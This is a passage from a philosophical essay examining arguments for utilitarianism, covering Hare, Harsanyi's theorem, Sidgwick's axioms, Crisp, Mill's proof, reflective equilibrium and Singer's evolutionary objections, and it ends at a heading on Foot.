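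Williams objected to combining everyone's preferences at all. He thought that a person who had taken them all on, whom he called the World Agent, would be in a bad state. Someone with conflicting wants usually relies on his values to decide which of them matter, but the World Agent has either no values or everybody's. Hare treats ideals as one more kind of preference, so Ruth may count her own only as she would count Sam's. On this method, the satisfaction that racists get from persecuting a minority counts in favour of persecution, although the minority's suffering should outweigh it. Hare replied that no actual Nazi had desires strong enough to outweigh the suffering. Williams's complaint was that the number of racists and the strength of their feelings should not count at all.

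The moral content of the derivation is in the last step, where Ruth gives Sam's preferences the same weight as her own and lets nothing else count. Nagel says that Hare has smuggled in the moral intuition on which Sidgwick based utilitarianism, that I should not prefer my own lesser good to another's greater good. Nagel calls this intuition perfectly respectable. It may be illogical for Ruth to make an exception of herself, but the intuition does not follow from logic. People ordinarily get something like it from the background, when a parent asks a child how she would like it if somebody did that to her. Even then, as Williams observes, they often imagine having another person's tastes without adopting that person's ideals.

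### Harsanyi's theorem

Hare gave little argument for adding up people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that he took this part of utilitarianism for granted, as Mill and Sidgwick had, and that Harsanyi finally supplied compelling arguments for it.

Harsanyi took his utility numbers from people's preferences about risks. Suppose Ivy prefers a month in Italy to a week in Wales, and a week in Wales to staying at home. Italy gets 10 and home gets 0. If she is indifferent between Wales for certain and a lottery with an even chance of Italy or home, Wales gets 5. If she would give up Wales only for a lottery with at least an 80 per cent chance of Italy, and home otherwise, Wales gets 8.

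This works if her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. She must be able to rank all the lotteries consistently. No outcome may be so good or bad that any chance of it, however small, would outweigh the other outcomes. And if she prefers Italy to Wales, she must also prefer a ticket with a one-in-three chance of Italy to an otherwise identical ticket that offers Wales instead. If she obeys these axioms, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero and unit of this utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

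The theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 has three premises.

1. Each individual's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms.
2. The social preferences, which rank lotteries as better or worse for everyone together, obey them too.
3. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them.

It follows that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum,

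W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

where W is social utility, each u is one person's utility and each a is a fixed weight. A constant may come into the formula as well, but it makes no difference to the ranking. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi used a stronger third premise, that society prefers one option to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. This makes every weight positive.

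An example with two people shows why these modest premises require a sum. Under a safe plan, each person certainly gets 5 units of utility. Under a risky plan, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each person expects 5 under either plan and is indifferent between them, so by the third premise society must be indifferent too. Adding utilities gives this result because the total is always 10, whereas adding their square roots would favor the safe plan, which scores about 4.5 to the risky plan's 3.2.

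Many people would prefer the safe plan because the risky one is certain to leave somebody with nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, acknowledges that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject premises like the third. Harsanyi called his version a weak and "hardly objectionable moral postulate". He was therefore trying to use only very weak moral premises, rather than none.

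The second premise may also have moral content, although it looks like a demand of pure reason. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, and giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than simply giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of doubt in 1967. A defender of the axioms can treat "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it without one" as different outcomes, but then needs the concept of fairness to describe them.

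### What the theorem leaves open

The three premises do not determine how much weight each person should have. Suppose option A has a utility of 6 for Ivy and 1 for Jack, and option B has 2 for Ivy and 3 for Jack. The totals are 7 for A and 5 for B. If we multiply Jack's whole scale by ten, his preferences stay the same, even among lotteries, because the unit was arbitrary. But his utilities are now 10 for A and 30 for B, so the totals are 16 for A and 32 for B, and B ranks higher. Giving Jack a weight of one tenth would restore the first ranking, but the theorem does not determine whether that would correct his scale or treat him unfairly.

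To get equal weights, Harsanyi added an axiom that society should treat different individuals equally, which is plainly a moral premise. The axiom also can't be applied until someone has put Ivy and Jack on a common scale. Harsanyi thought people do this whenever they decide which hungry member of the family should have the last nut. They imagine being in each person's place, allow for differences of taste and upbringing, and assume that otherwise people react in much the same way. He admitted that no observation could directly confirm this assumption, but pointed out that people rely on it when they take others to be conscious. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that the comparison depends on the ability to see other people as people, which Nora does not have.

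An earlier argument, which Harsanyi made in 1953, assumes equal weights. He asked what social system a rational person would choose if he had the same chance of occupying every position in it. The axioms imply that he would choose the one with the highest average utility. Harsanyi asked this because he thought a millionaire who favours capitalism for making him rich is expressing a personal preference rather than a moral judgment. Most people would agree, but this is a view about what morality requires, and rational choice theory does not require the millionaire to disregard his wealth.

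Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the numbers may not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. The numbers summarise choices among lotteries, so a week in Wales may get 5 because Ivy hates gambling, even if it would do her only three tenths as much good as a month in Italy. Weymark, who put Sen's criticism into formal terms, explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that it arises because expected utility theory needs only an order of preference among lotteries, whereas utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

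The difference can change which outcome society prefers. Suppose everyone is so averse to risk that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. In the earlier choice between 6 units of welfare each and a split of 11 and 2, the unequal outcome was better according to the principle of utility, but the equal one has the larger sum of square roots. Harsanyi's premises can all be true here, with equal weights, and society will still prefer the equal outcome, which a utilitarian about welfare rejects.

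Harsanyi answered that attitudes to risk reveal how much things matter to people. Someone who risks his life to escape a despotic country because its government will not let him go to university presumably cares a great deal about education. The risk is good evidence in his case, but some people enjoy danger, and numbers based on their choices do not separate that enjoyment from the importance of what they hope to win.

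Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a more formal defence. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks certain outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and assume she can extend her ranking to lotteries while still meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that her welfare numbers must then match the utilities that people's choices reveal, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those same numbers. The proof does not fix the weights, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen, not giving a foundation for utilitarianism. Someone who holds the priority view would in any case refuse to let the imaginary utilitarian define welfare.

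Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. If somebody asks for a cube twice as big as another, he may mean twice as wide or twice the volume, and there may be no fact about which he meant. She suggests that before decision theory, it was similarly unsettled what it meant for one improvement in welfare to be twice as great as another, and that Harsanyi settled this sensibly. On her view, nobody can insist that Ivy's week in Wales is really worth 3. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi has established at most the weighted form of utilitarianism. Her defence also leaves the principle without a definite content of its own, because a convention about gambling now supplies part of the meaning of "greatest total welfare".

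In Harsanyi's argument, then, the moral content comes mainly from the third premise and the axiom of equal treatment. People can understand both without the concept of cruelty or of a promise, and reason alone does not compel anyone to accept them. Harsanyi drew on background concepts much more openly when he specified which preferences society should count. He excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but Williams complained that he did not explain how to define this class. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice are thick concepts, and a sadist's preferences about lotteries can obey the axioms.

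### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick stated his moral premises openly and thought some of them were as evident to reason as the axioms of mathematics. In *The Methods of Ethics* he first set out an axiom of justice, that if an act is right for one person and not for another, their natures or circumstances must differ in some way beyond their being two different people. His axiom of prudence is that a person should care equally about all the parts of her life, so she should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely because it comes sooner. The axiom of benevolence, which matters most for utilitarianism, is that from "the point of view of the universe", one individual's good is no more important than the equal good of another, and that a rational being should aim at good in general rather than at some part of it.

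Sidgwick counted a conviction as self-evident only if its terms were clear, it survived careful reflection, it was consistent with the others, and competent judges agreed about it. He also argued for utilitarianism from common-sense morality, but he intended his axioms to stand without that support.

Someone who understands "good" and "individual" can understand the axiom of benevolence without knowing anything about promises or rudeness. If the axiom is self-evident, she also does not need verdicts on particular cases as evidence for it. Sidgwick therefore answers the isolation objection better than Hare does. The axiom has definite content and an evident point, and its authority is supposed to come from reason.

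The axiom alone does not clearly establish the principle of utility. It requires me to give up 3 units of good so that someone else can gain 5. It less clearly requires me to take 5 units from one person so that six others can gain 1 each, because there I am not preferring my own good to anybody's, and none of the six has as much at stake as the person who loses. To Sidgwick the second requirement was obvious, because he took for granted that good in general is the sum of the goods of individuals.

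Sidgwick also found it as reasonable for a person to aim at her own greatest happiness as at the general happiness, and he could not show that the two would always coincide in a world without divine rewards. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend his axioms in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), try to use evolutionary theory to resolve this conflict in favour of the general happiness. They say that an intuition is most reliable when careful thinkers reach it independently and it cannot plausibly be explained as the product of evolution or some other process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Natural selection would have favoured people who put themselves and their children first, whatever people actually have reason to do, but it would hardly have favoured people who cared equally about strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people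 grasp the axiom of benevolence through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things and also enables people to do advanced mathematics.

This is a stronger argument against selfishness than for utilitarianism. Evolution would also explain why people think pain is bad, since animals that did not mind injuries would have died young, and hedonism depends on that belief. A hedonist can reply that people know from experience that pain is bad, which seems right about their own pain. Belief in impartial benevolence may also have an explanation unrelated to its truth, since traders, missionaries and rulers of large empires have all had practical reasons to teach people to care about strangers.

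Williams doubted the comparison with mathematics. Visitors to another culture who heard people apparently denying that two and two make four would look for a better translator, but if they heard people denying that a stranger's good matters as much as a brother's, they would probably have understood them correctly. He added that calling the power to know such truths "intuition" explains nothing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people who have not reflected are not competent judges. But Ross reflected carefully and found it self-evident that people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and it is hard to disqualify him without already relying on the axiom.

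### Crisp's proposal to do without moral concepts

In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Roger Crisp goes further than Sidgwick in removing background concepts. He proposes that philosophers build ethical theory starting from welfare and reasons for action, without the concepts of wrongness, duty, virtue, cruelty, kindness or justice. He does not want people to stop calling murder wrong in ordinary life. In his theory, everyone has a reason to promote her own welfare and a reason to promote welfare impartially. Crisp is not a utilitarian, since he gives people's own welfare independent weight and limits the sacrifices they have reason to make. But if his method works, a utilitarian could use it too.

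Crisp compares the morality that people live by with the law. Both forbid some acts and keep people in order, the law by punishment and morality by guilt and blame. Both developed out of emotions such as fear and anger. Morality works best if people believe that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason not to do it, and Crisp thinks this is enough to explain why they believe it. A man who is about to kill somebody already has a very strong reason to stop, because of what his victim will lose. Crisp doubts that the moral rule against killing gives him an extra reason. Crisp also imagines a community of rational beings so benevolent that they need no sanctions, only some rules for cooperating. He thinks they would lack nothing if they had never heard of wrongness.

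Brad Hooker replied in 2022. He agreed that moral beliefs help to keep people in order, but pointed out that a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is false. His main objection is that people want to know more than which act they have most reason to do. Suppose a woman is exhausted after helping flood victims all day, and has done far more than anyone else. If she helps one more person, that person will gain 6 units of welfare, and if she goes home, she will gain 5. Considered impartially, she has more reason to stay. Most people would still say that she may go home, and that staying would be admirable because she doesn't have to.

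Crisp can say that she has already sacrificed so much that she no longer has a reason to help, or that her reason to rest is now stronger. Hooker then reverses the example. If going home would benefit her by 6 units and her help would benefit the other person by only 5, she may still stay, and people will admire her for it. A theory that mentions only the balance of reasons shows only which reasons are stronger. To show what she is free to do whichever reasons are stronger, it must distinguish reasons that require an act from reasons that merely count in its favour, and Hooker thinks that "require" is a moral concept. Crisp might answer that whether she is permitted to do something depends only on whether other people would blame her for it. But they might blame her unfairly, and he has no concept of fairness with which to correct them.

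Hooker also doubts that the benevolent community could manage without the concepts of desert and loyalty. Suppose Jill has written a much better novel than Jack, and the critics, judging only the books, give Jack the higher praise. Jill deserves more praise, even if praising Jack makes everyone slightly happier. A member of the community might also spend Sunday helping a stranger instead of a friend because the stranger would benefit slightly more. Hooker thinks she owes her friend some priority. Benevolent people who lacked these concepts would not notice that anything had gone wrong in either case.

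If Crisp's starting point has any moral content, it is in the claim that there is a reason to promote welfare impartially, which he regards as ethical but not moral. Many people would consider a reason to help strangers a clear example of a moral reason, but the label matters little. The claim needs some of the background concepts for its meaning, since it mentions welfare and implies that there are beings who have it. It does not need the concept of cruelty, provided that welfare has no moral conditions, so that a sadist's pleasure improves his life just as anyone else's pleasure improves theirs.

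Crisp thinks that common-sense moral rules are too controversial to test such a theory, and that those worth keeping depend on deeper reasons. Hooker accepts that the rules may depend on something deeper, and he too would judge whole moral codes by their effect on people's welfare, with extra weight for the worse off. But he is more confident that it is wrong to break promises or punish innocent people without a very good reason than he is of any single principle that would explain why. He would reject a principle that conflicted with those convictions.

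## The reply that every theory grows out of a background

Hare, Harsanyi, Sidgwick and Crisp all needed at least one ethical premise. A utilitarian may answer that people in every subject start from some background. Louis Pasteur's argument that microbes cause disease required readers who had the concept of disease and accepted some of what doctors had observed about fevers, and nobody thinks less of the germ theory because of this.

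The background reply applies to a theory's meaning and evidence as well as its origin. In every field, people understand a theory using concepts they already have and judge it partly by beliefs they already hold, yet some of these theories are justified. Anyone who counts this dependence against ethical theories in particular must therefore show that ethics is different.

The reply is a good argument and removes an objection to utilitarianism, but it does not give a reason to believe the theory. Astrology also grew out of a background, which included careful records of the planets and a natural wish to know the future. Defenders of utilitarianism have had to look elsewhere for a reason to believe it.

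### Mill's almanac

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill answers critics who complained that people have no time to calculate an act's effects on the general happiness before acting. He replies that they can use secondary principles, the familiar moral rules, which he compares to the Nautical Almanack. Sailors go to sea with an almanac in which astronomers have already calculated the positions of the stars, and nobody concludes that navigation has nothing to do with astronomy. Mill adds that every moral system needs subordinate principles to apply its fundamental one, so this need is no argument against any particular system.

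The comparison explains how a very general principle can guide people who seldom think about it. It does not show that the familiar rules come from that principle, since nobody calculated the rule against lying the way astronomers calculate the almanac from a theory. Mill's answer was that the principle had influenced morality without people noticing, because what they approve of depends largely on what they think will affect their happiness. But on Wogeo, this kind of influence seems to have produced a rule against robbing one's neighbours and no rule against robbing people from another district. Rules that people develop by noticing what affects their own happiness may be a poor guide to everyone's happiness.

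Mill also compared the first principles of a science to the roots of a tree, which can do their work without anyone uncovering them. Mathematicians, for example, were confident about algebra long before they agreed on its foundations. Mill expected ethics to be different, because all action has some end and rules of action seem to get their character from the end they serve. People should therefore be able to find a test of right and wrong without already knowing what is right, and then use the test to find out. If so, the familiar rules cannot be the main evidence for the principle of utility, which needs independent support.

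### Mill's proof

Mill offered this support in his fourth chapter. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire other things only as means to happiness or as parts of it.
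5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct.

The fourth step looks false, since people want virtue and money as well as happiness. Mill replied that a miser first wants money for what it will buy and later wants it for itself, and that by then having money is part of his happiness. Virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way.

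Philosophers have found fault with nearly every step. Mill supported the first by observing that the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worth desiring. The third step seems to go from what each person wants to what everyone wants, but every child at a party may want a large slice of cake without wanting all the others to have one. The fourth step risks being empty, because if anything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of his happiness, it is hard to imagine a desire that would refute Mill. Priestley (1985), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, finds a gap in the last step too. Even if only happiness is desirable as an end, concluding that people should maximise it requires the further premise that they should always do whatever has the most desirable consequences. Mill took this consequentialist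 part of utilitarianism for granted, but Ross denied it.

Mill warned that he could not prove an ultimate end in the usual sense, only present considerations that might persuade a reasonable person. The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks this warning was sensible. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he distinguishes two models of moral argument. On the first, which he calls apodeictic, a person must produce facts or principles that his opponent cannot help accepting and that are enough to prove the opponent wrong. On the second, which he calls ad hominem though it has nothing to do with insults, a person starts from something his opponent already accepts, perhaps without realising it, and shows that the opponent cannot hold both this and his present view if he thinks clearly.

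Taylor's example is an argument with a Nazi. It would be hopeless to argue with someone who lucidly believed that killing innocent people was not wrong. But Taylor points out that the Nazis never attacked the ban on murder directly. They said their victims were not really of the same species, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. Reasoning can show that these excuses are absurd, even if the people who make them will not listen.

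Taylor reads Mill's proof as an argument of the second kind. On this reading, Mill is telling his opponents that they already live by the principle of utility in a confused way, and that they will see this if they think about what they want. Taylor approves of the strategy but thinks Mill botched it. A man who cannot stop wanting cigarettes does not thereby have a reason to smoke. If he lost the desire, his goal of having another cigarette would lapse. But if he stopped caring whether his children were hurt, people would think something was wrong with him. Taylor says that people "strongly evaluate" goals of this second sort, and he thinks moral goals are among them. Mill needed to show that all such goals, when clearly understood, involve the general happiness, but at most he showed that people cannot help wanting to be happy.

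### Sidgwick's appeal to common sense

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick also had an argument for people who did not accept his axioms, and he saw that it would have to be peculiar. Suppose his opponent thinks the rules of truthfulness and justice are final. If Sidgwick accepts those rules completely as premises, he cannot reach a principle that sometimes overrules them. If he rejects them, he is no longer arguing from anything his opponent believes. So he granted that the rules are valid up to a point, and then argued that they need a more comprehensive principle to complete them.

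Sidgwick first had to find out what the moral rules were. He admitted that ordinary moral opinions are often loose and contradictory, but he thought it unfair to dismiss them for that reason, and he spent many chapters trying to state them exactly. He found that people agree on telling the truth but disagree about whether they may lie to an invalid for his own good. They agree that justice is important but are vague about what it requires. Rules also conflict with one another, and people state the same rule differently.

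The positive half of the argument is that people already use utility to settle these difficulties. Suppose two brothers are selling a house with a leaking roof and disagree about whether keeping quiet would be dishonest. They will soon be arguing about consequences, one saying that nobody could safely buy a house if sellers behaved like that, and the other that buyers have surveyors. Sidgwick adds that people expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from most people, and that these differences generally match differences in how useful the virtues are. He concludes that common sense is at least unconsciously utilitarian. He does not want common sense and the principle of utility to agree perfectly, because then adopting the principle would not change what anyone did.

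Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that Sidgwick often moves from the fact that consequences matter in common-sense morality to the conclusion that nothing else does. Suppose a cyclist damages a neighbour's gate. He can spend Saturday mending it, which would be worth 10 units of welfare to the neighbour, or helping a stranger, which would be worth 11. Under the principle of utility, he should help the stranger. Under common-sense morality, he should mend the gate, although he would be excused if the stranger's life were in danger. Common-sense morality therefore takes account of consequences, but also of the fact that he did the damage.

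Ross's theory describes this pattern well, since what he called prima facie duties still count when a more urgent one overrides them. In one of his examples, someone who has promised to meet a friend comes upon the victims of a serious accident. He ought to help them, but the promise still counts, so he should feel some compunction about breaking it and may owe his friend something afterwards. Sidgwick thought that when two such rules conflict, at least one needs correcting. Hurka replies that they do not contradict each other, since each correctly describes one aspect of the situation.

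Sidgwick could still complain that Ross offers no exact way to weigh a promise against an injury, but he thought that people can compare pleasures only roughly and did not treat this as an objection to hedonism. His complaint that the rules have vague boundaries is stronger. If it is self-evident that people should keep their promises, it ought to be clear what counts as a promise. Hurka concedes that this is a serious difficulty, but suspects that it also affects utilitarians, who have to say whether they mean the total or the average amount of good.

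### When growth counts as support

Sidgwick called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form" of morality. He thought morality had always been developing towards utilitarianism but had not begun as a device for promoting happiness. The further back he looked in history, the less people seemed to connect their rules with the general happiness. Aristotle, for example, confined courage to the dangers of war. Sidgwick could explain this by the close connection between a Greek's happiness and the safety of his city, which enemies often threatened, but Aristotle never gave this explanation himself.

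To call a later stage adult is to say that it is better, or at least more complete, and the direction of change does not show this. Milk left in the sun turns sour, but sour milk is not the adult form of milk. As evidence that morality had improved, Sidgwick argued that people had come to foresee the consequences of their acts more fully and to feel more sympathy for others. The first change is plainly an advance in knowledge. The second is an advance only if other people's welfare matters, so here Sidgwick's history relies on something like his axiom of benevolence and cannot be independent evidence for it.

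Taylor argues more generally that the way someone comes to change their view can count in favour of the new view. Before Galileo, followers of Aristotle believed that nothing keeps moving unless something keeps pushing it, and they looked in vain for whatever pushes a cannonball after it has left the cannon. Later physicists held that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. This removed the problem and explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck. Nobody could give an equally good account of how a move in the opposite direction would be progress. Taylor thinks something similar happens in ordinary life. For example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises this assumption is false, he has good reason to trust his new view of his feelings, since he reached it by clearing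 up a confusion.

His moral example is the public torture of a man convicted of parricide in eighteenth-century France. The people who approved of such punishments already objected to causing pain, but they thought that a terrible crime had disturbed the order of the world and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people have good reason to give up this belief, the objection to causing pain is no longer outweighed.

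So a theory can get support from its background when people reach it by correcting something they can recognise as a mistake. Someone who drifted into the theory, or adopted it because his friends had, would not have that support. Such support does not require premises that everybody must accept, and it serves a utilitarian better than Mill's proof does.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers now describe the relation between principles and ordinary judgments as reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to Skelton's *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (2010), Rawls thought Sidgwick was already using a version of this method and defended utilitarianism on the ground that it agreed with common sense better than its competitors did. Peter Singer disagrees, and thinks Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by appeal to self-evident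 principles.

Rawls starts with considered judgments, which a person makes calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgments, and where the two conflict, she may change either. As *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a narrow equilibrium contains only her considered judgments and a small set of principles that organises them. A wide equilibrium also includes rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and relevant beliefs on subjects such as psychology and society.

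Suppose Clara is thinking about two men who drive home equally drunk from the same party. One arrives safely, and the other hits and kills a woman crossing the road. Clara's considered judgment is that the first deserves a fine and the second eight years in prison. But she also accepts the principle that people deserve punishment only for what they can control. The men made the same choice, and neither controlled where the woman was.

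Clara is surer of her judgment than of her principle, so she changes the principle to say that people deserve punishment for the harm they cause. Then she remembers a careful driver who killed a child when the child ran out from behind a van, and she does not think he deserved prison. She changes the principle again to cover only harm that results from a choice the person knew was dangerous. This fits her judgments about all three drivers, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium about them.

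Now she widens her inquiry to psychology and learns that people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. She also asks what punishment is for. If it is meant to discourage drunk driving, it can influence only the decision to drive, which both men made. If it is meant to give people what their bad choices deserve, both men deserve the same punishment, because their choices were equally bad. She begins to suspect that she originally confused what the second driver deserves with how terrible the death was. She returns to her first principle and decides that both men should get two years, although the second also owes something to the woman's family.

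Clara's upbringing may explain why she first thought the second driver deserved eight years, but her reason for her current view is that it fits her other beliefs better than the alternatives she has considered. This is how the method is supposed to justify a view reached from a particular background. It does not guarantee agreement, because someone who believes that sentences should express a community's grief may go through the same steps and still think the driver deserves eight years.

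### Singer's objection

Singer thinks that philosophers who work in this way respect ordinary opinion too much. In a passage quoted in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, he says that nothing about what people ought to do follows from what most of them think they ought to do. If philosophers forget this, he adds, moral philosophy can only preserve the status quo. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, Singer (2005) therefore rejects Rawls's model as a way of testing moral theories.

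The charge is fair against narrow equilibrium. A seventeenth-century judge could have made his principles about witches agree with his verdicts on them. Wide equilibrium would have been harder to reach, because he would have had to consider the evidence that there were no witches. Still, a person has to use some of her existing beliefs to decide how much a new argument matters, and if enough of those beliefs are prejudices, even a wide inquiry may not correct them.

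In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that science now gives people more specific reasons for distrust. David Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, and his nephews more than his cousins, and that common ideas of duty follow the same order. Singer explains this by natural selection, since people share more genes with closer relatives. He thinks fairness began in a similar way. A monkey that picks parasites off others does badly if they never return the favour, so it benefits from recognising and punishing cheats. Humans could have developed ideas of loyalty, obligation and desert from such habits.

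Singer also describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about a brother and sister on holiday who have sex once, using two forms of birth control. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and mention the danger of inbreeding or emotional harm. When they remember that the story rules out such harm, many still say it was wrong but admit that they cannot explain why.

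The example that interests Singer most is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Most people say that a bystander should throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most also say that he should not save the five by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal, as it is on the footbridge. Singer suggests that because our ancestors could push one another to death but had no switches, people evolved a strong reaction only to the first kind of killing. According to *Fresh Air?*, he concludes that such reactions are not evidence for testing moral principles, and that reflective equilibrium is mistaken in treating them as such.

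This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the background reply. A utilitarian who says that a theory's origin does not count against it cannot dismiss the footbridge judgment merely by describing its origin. He needs the further premise that natural selection would have produced the judgment whether or not it was true. Natural selection also produced eyesight, but it favoured animals that judged distances accurately, so this explanation is a reason to trust eyesight. Selection does not seem to have favoured true moral judgments about cases like the footbridge in the same way.

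The same premise causes trouble for utilitarians. Evolution easily explains why people think pain is bad, and it can also explain why they think death is bad and want to help someone who is crying. Singer can reply, as he and de Lazari-Radek did in defending Sidgwick, that evolution does not explain impartiality. But impartiality by itself only requires treating everyone's good alike. It doesn't determine what is good for anyone, and a person who cared about nobody would be perfectly impartial. Singer thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is more a matter of reason than of evolved feeling. That may be true of the arithmetic, but the judgment also assumes that each death is bad. If evolutionary explanations discredit that assumption, utilitarians have no basis for counting more deaths as worse.

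He may say that he has reflected on the badness of pain and death and still finds it obvious. That is reasonable, but Ross could say the same about promises. A general argument from evolution therefore leaves both of them with too few judgments to rely on. A more limited argument might show that a particular judgment is unreliable by comparing it with others that people have better reason to trust. Clara did this when she used psychology to question her view of the second driver, and it is part of reflective equilibrium rather than an alternative to it.

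Haidt's story shows that such arguments need care. The brother and sister took a serious risk of hurting each other and were lucky that it turned out well, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. People who say the siblings acted wrongly may have a better reason than they managed to give.

### Other theories from the same background

Defenders of other ethical theories can also use the background reply. Ross can say that his theory grew out of ordinary ideas about promises, gratitude and injury, and that every theory grows out of something. Kant claimed to find his principle in the moral reasoning of ordinary people. Hursthouse starts from words such as "honest" and "cruel", which people already know how to use. If the reply defends utilitarianism, it defends all of these theories as well, and they cannot all be true.

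Taylor himself points out that his arguments about change have a similar limit. They show that one view is better than another, but leave open whether a third is better than both. The change in attitudes to torture supports the conviction that people should not inflict pain without a very good reason. Utilitarians hold that conviction, but so do Ross and most other people who have written about ethics since.

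Sidgwick overlooked this limit when he compared utilitarianism with common sense. Hurka argues that Sidgwick usually had in mind rules that people must obey whatever the consequences, and that Rashdall and Moore, two later consequentialists, also ignored more moderate views. Suppose a man with a knife asks a shopkeeper which way his wife went. An absolute rule against lying requires the shopkeeper to tell him or say nothing. Allowing her to lie is an improvement, and a utilitarian can explain why. But Ross would allow it too, because saving a life outweighs the duty to tell the truth. So rejecting the absolute rule does not yet give someone a reason to prefer one theory to the other.

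To choose between the theories, people need cases where the two differ, such as the cyclist and the gate. There, Ross's theory agrees with common sense and the principle of utility does not. A utilitarian can point out that his theory is simpler and explains why 10 units to the neighbour should give way to 11 for the stranger, whereas Ross can say only that at some point the stranger's need becomes great enough. These are real advantages. But if agreement with considered judgments is evidence, the gate is evidence for Ross. The utilitarian has to show that people are wrong about the gate, and he cannot do this by observing that his principle, like theirs, grew out of what people already believed.

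## Whether a theory can correct the concepts it grew from

Utilitarians were sometimes among the first to point out people's serious moral mistakes. In the eighteenth century, English law generally let a man beat his own horse to death. Bentham objected in a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to leave someone to the mercy of a tormentor, and that people might one day discover the same about the number of a creature's legs. He considered whether the ability to reason or talk could justify the line between humans and animals, and pointed out that a grown horse is more rational than a day-old baby. He concluded that what mattered was whether a creature could suffer.

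Bentham appealed to a value his readers already held. They thought pain was bad for whoever felt it, and they knew that horses felt it. He showed them that having four legs, having fur and being unable to talk had nothing to do with the badness of pain, so they had no reason to ignore it in horses.

Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) is a similar case. At the time, a husband in England owned his wife's earnings and had legal control of their children, and many people thought this natural. Mill asked whether there had ever been a domination that did not seem natural to those who possessed it. He argued that nobody could know what women were like by nature while parents and teachers brought them up to submit. He added that if women really could not do certain work, there was no need to forbid it.

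A critic of general theories may doubt that the principle of utility contributed much in either case. English speakers already had the word "cruel", and a clergyman, Humphrey Primatt, had published a book on the sin of cruelty to animals thirteen years before Bentham's footnote. The law Parliament passed in 1822 banned the "cruel and improper" treatment of cattle. Mary Wollstonecraft had argued for women's education in 1792 by appealing to reason and virtue, and Mill himself wrote constantly of tyranny, slavery and justice. Perhaps reformers only extended thick concepts to cases people had overlooked.

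But reformers needed a reason to apply concepts like cruelty to the treatment of animals. Somebody in 1780 could have said that only people can be victims of cruelty, just as only people can be victims of murder. To show that this was wrong, they had to say what a beaten horse had in common with a beaten child, and the obvious answer is that both suffer. A principle about suffering also reaches cases that the word "cruel" does not. A farmer who keeps hens in painfully small cages, and is sorry about it, may not be cruel, but the hens' pain still counts. Bentham still thought that people could kill animals for food, partly because a butcher usually kills them more quickly than they would die in nature.

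The case of women supports the principle less well. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a wife who has learned not to want an education loses nothing by going without one. Mill knew that men had trained women to want what suited men, so he needed a view of welfare on which freedom was good for a woman whether or not she wanted it. He also argued that equality would double the number of minds available to serve humanity. This is a utilitarian argument, but a husband who took his wife's wages would have wronged her even if humanity had not needed more minds.

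In both cases, then, a general idea showed that a limit was arbitrary. But the idea was that suffering or subjection matters no matter who undergoes it, and Ross could accept that as readily as Bentham. People could support either reform without believing that total welfare settles every moral question.

### Foot on the best state of affairs

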